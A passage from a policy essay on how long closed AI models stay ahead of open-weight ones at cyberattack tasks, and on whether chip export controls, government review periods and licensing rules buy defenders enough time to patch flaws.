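The gap between closed and open-weight models also varies by ability. There was no gap for the demonstration in Amazon's report, because the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could match Fable. But the leading closed models may be months ahead at attacking a hardened network unaided, and withholding them from an attacker would make a real difference for that long.

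Controls on chips and weights can affect how long a developer's lead lasts. BIS has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Moonshot still trained Kimi K3, but the restrictions may well have delayed it. The new rule could add to the delay by making large clusters harder to rent. If someone stole a copy of Astra, OpenAI's lead over the thief would end within hours.

A government can use the time to let defenders work with a new model before attackers get anything comparable. The voluntary review in Trump's June order follows this logic, but its 30 days of government access could use up a substantial part of a three- or four-month lag. A licensing rule that took years to negotiate, as the intrusion-software control did, would take effect after several generations of open-weight models had matched whatever it covered.

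Even a few months may not be enough time to write patches, because few of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects had one by late May. Keeping Mythos away from attackers would have protected the users of those projects only if someone had written the missing patches before a similar model became available to download.
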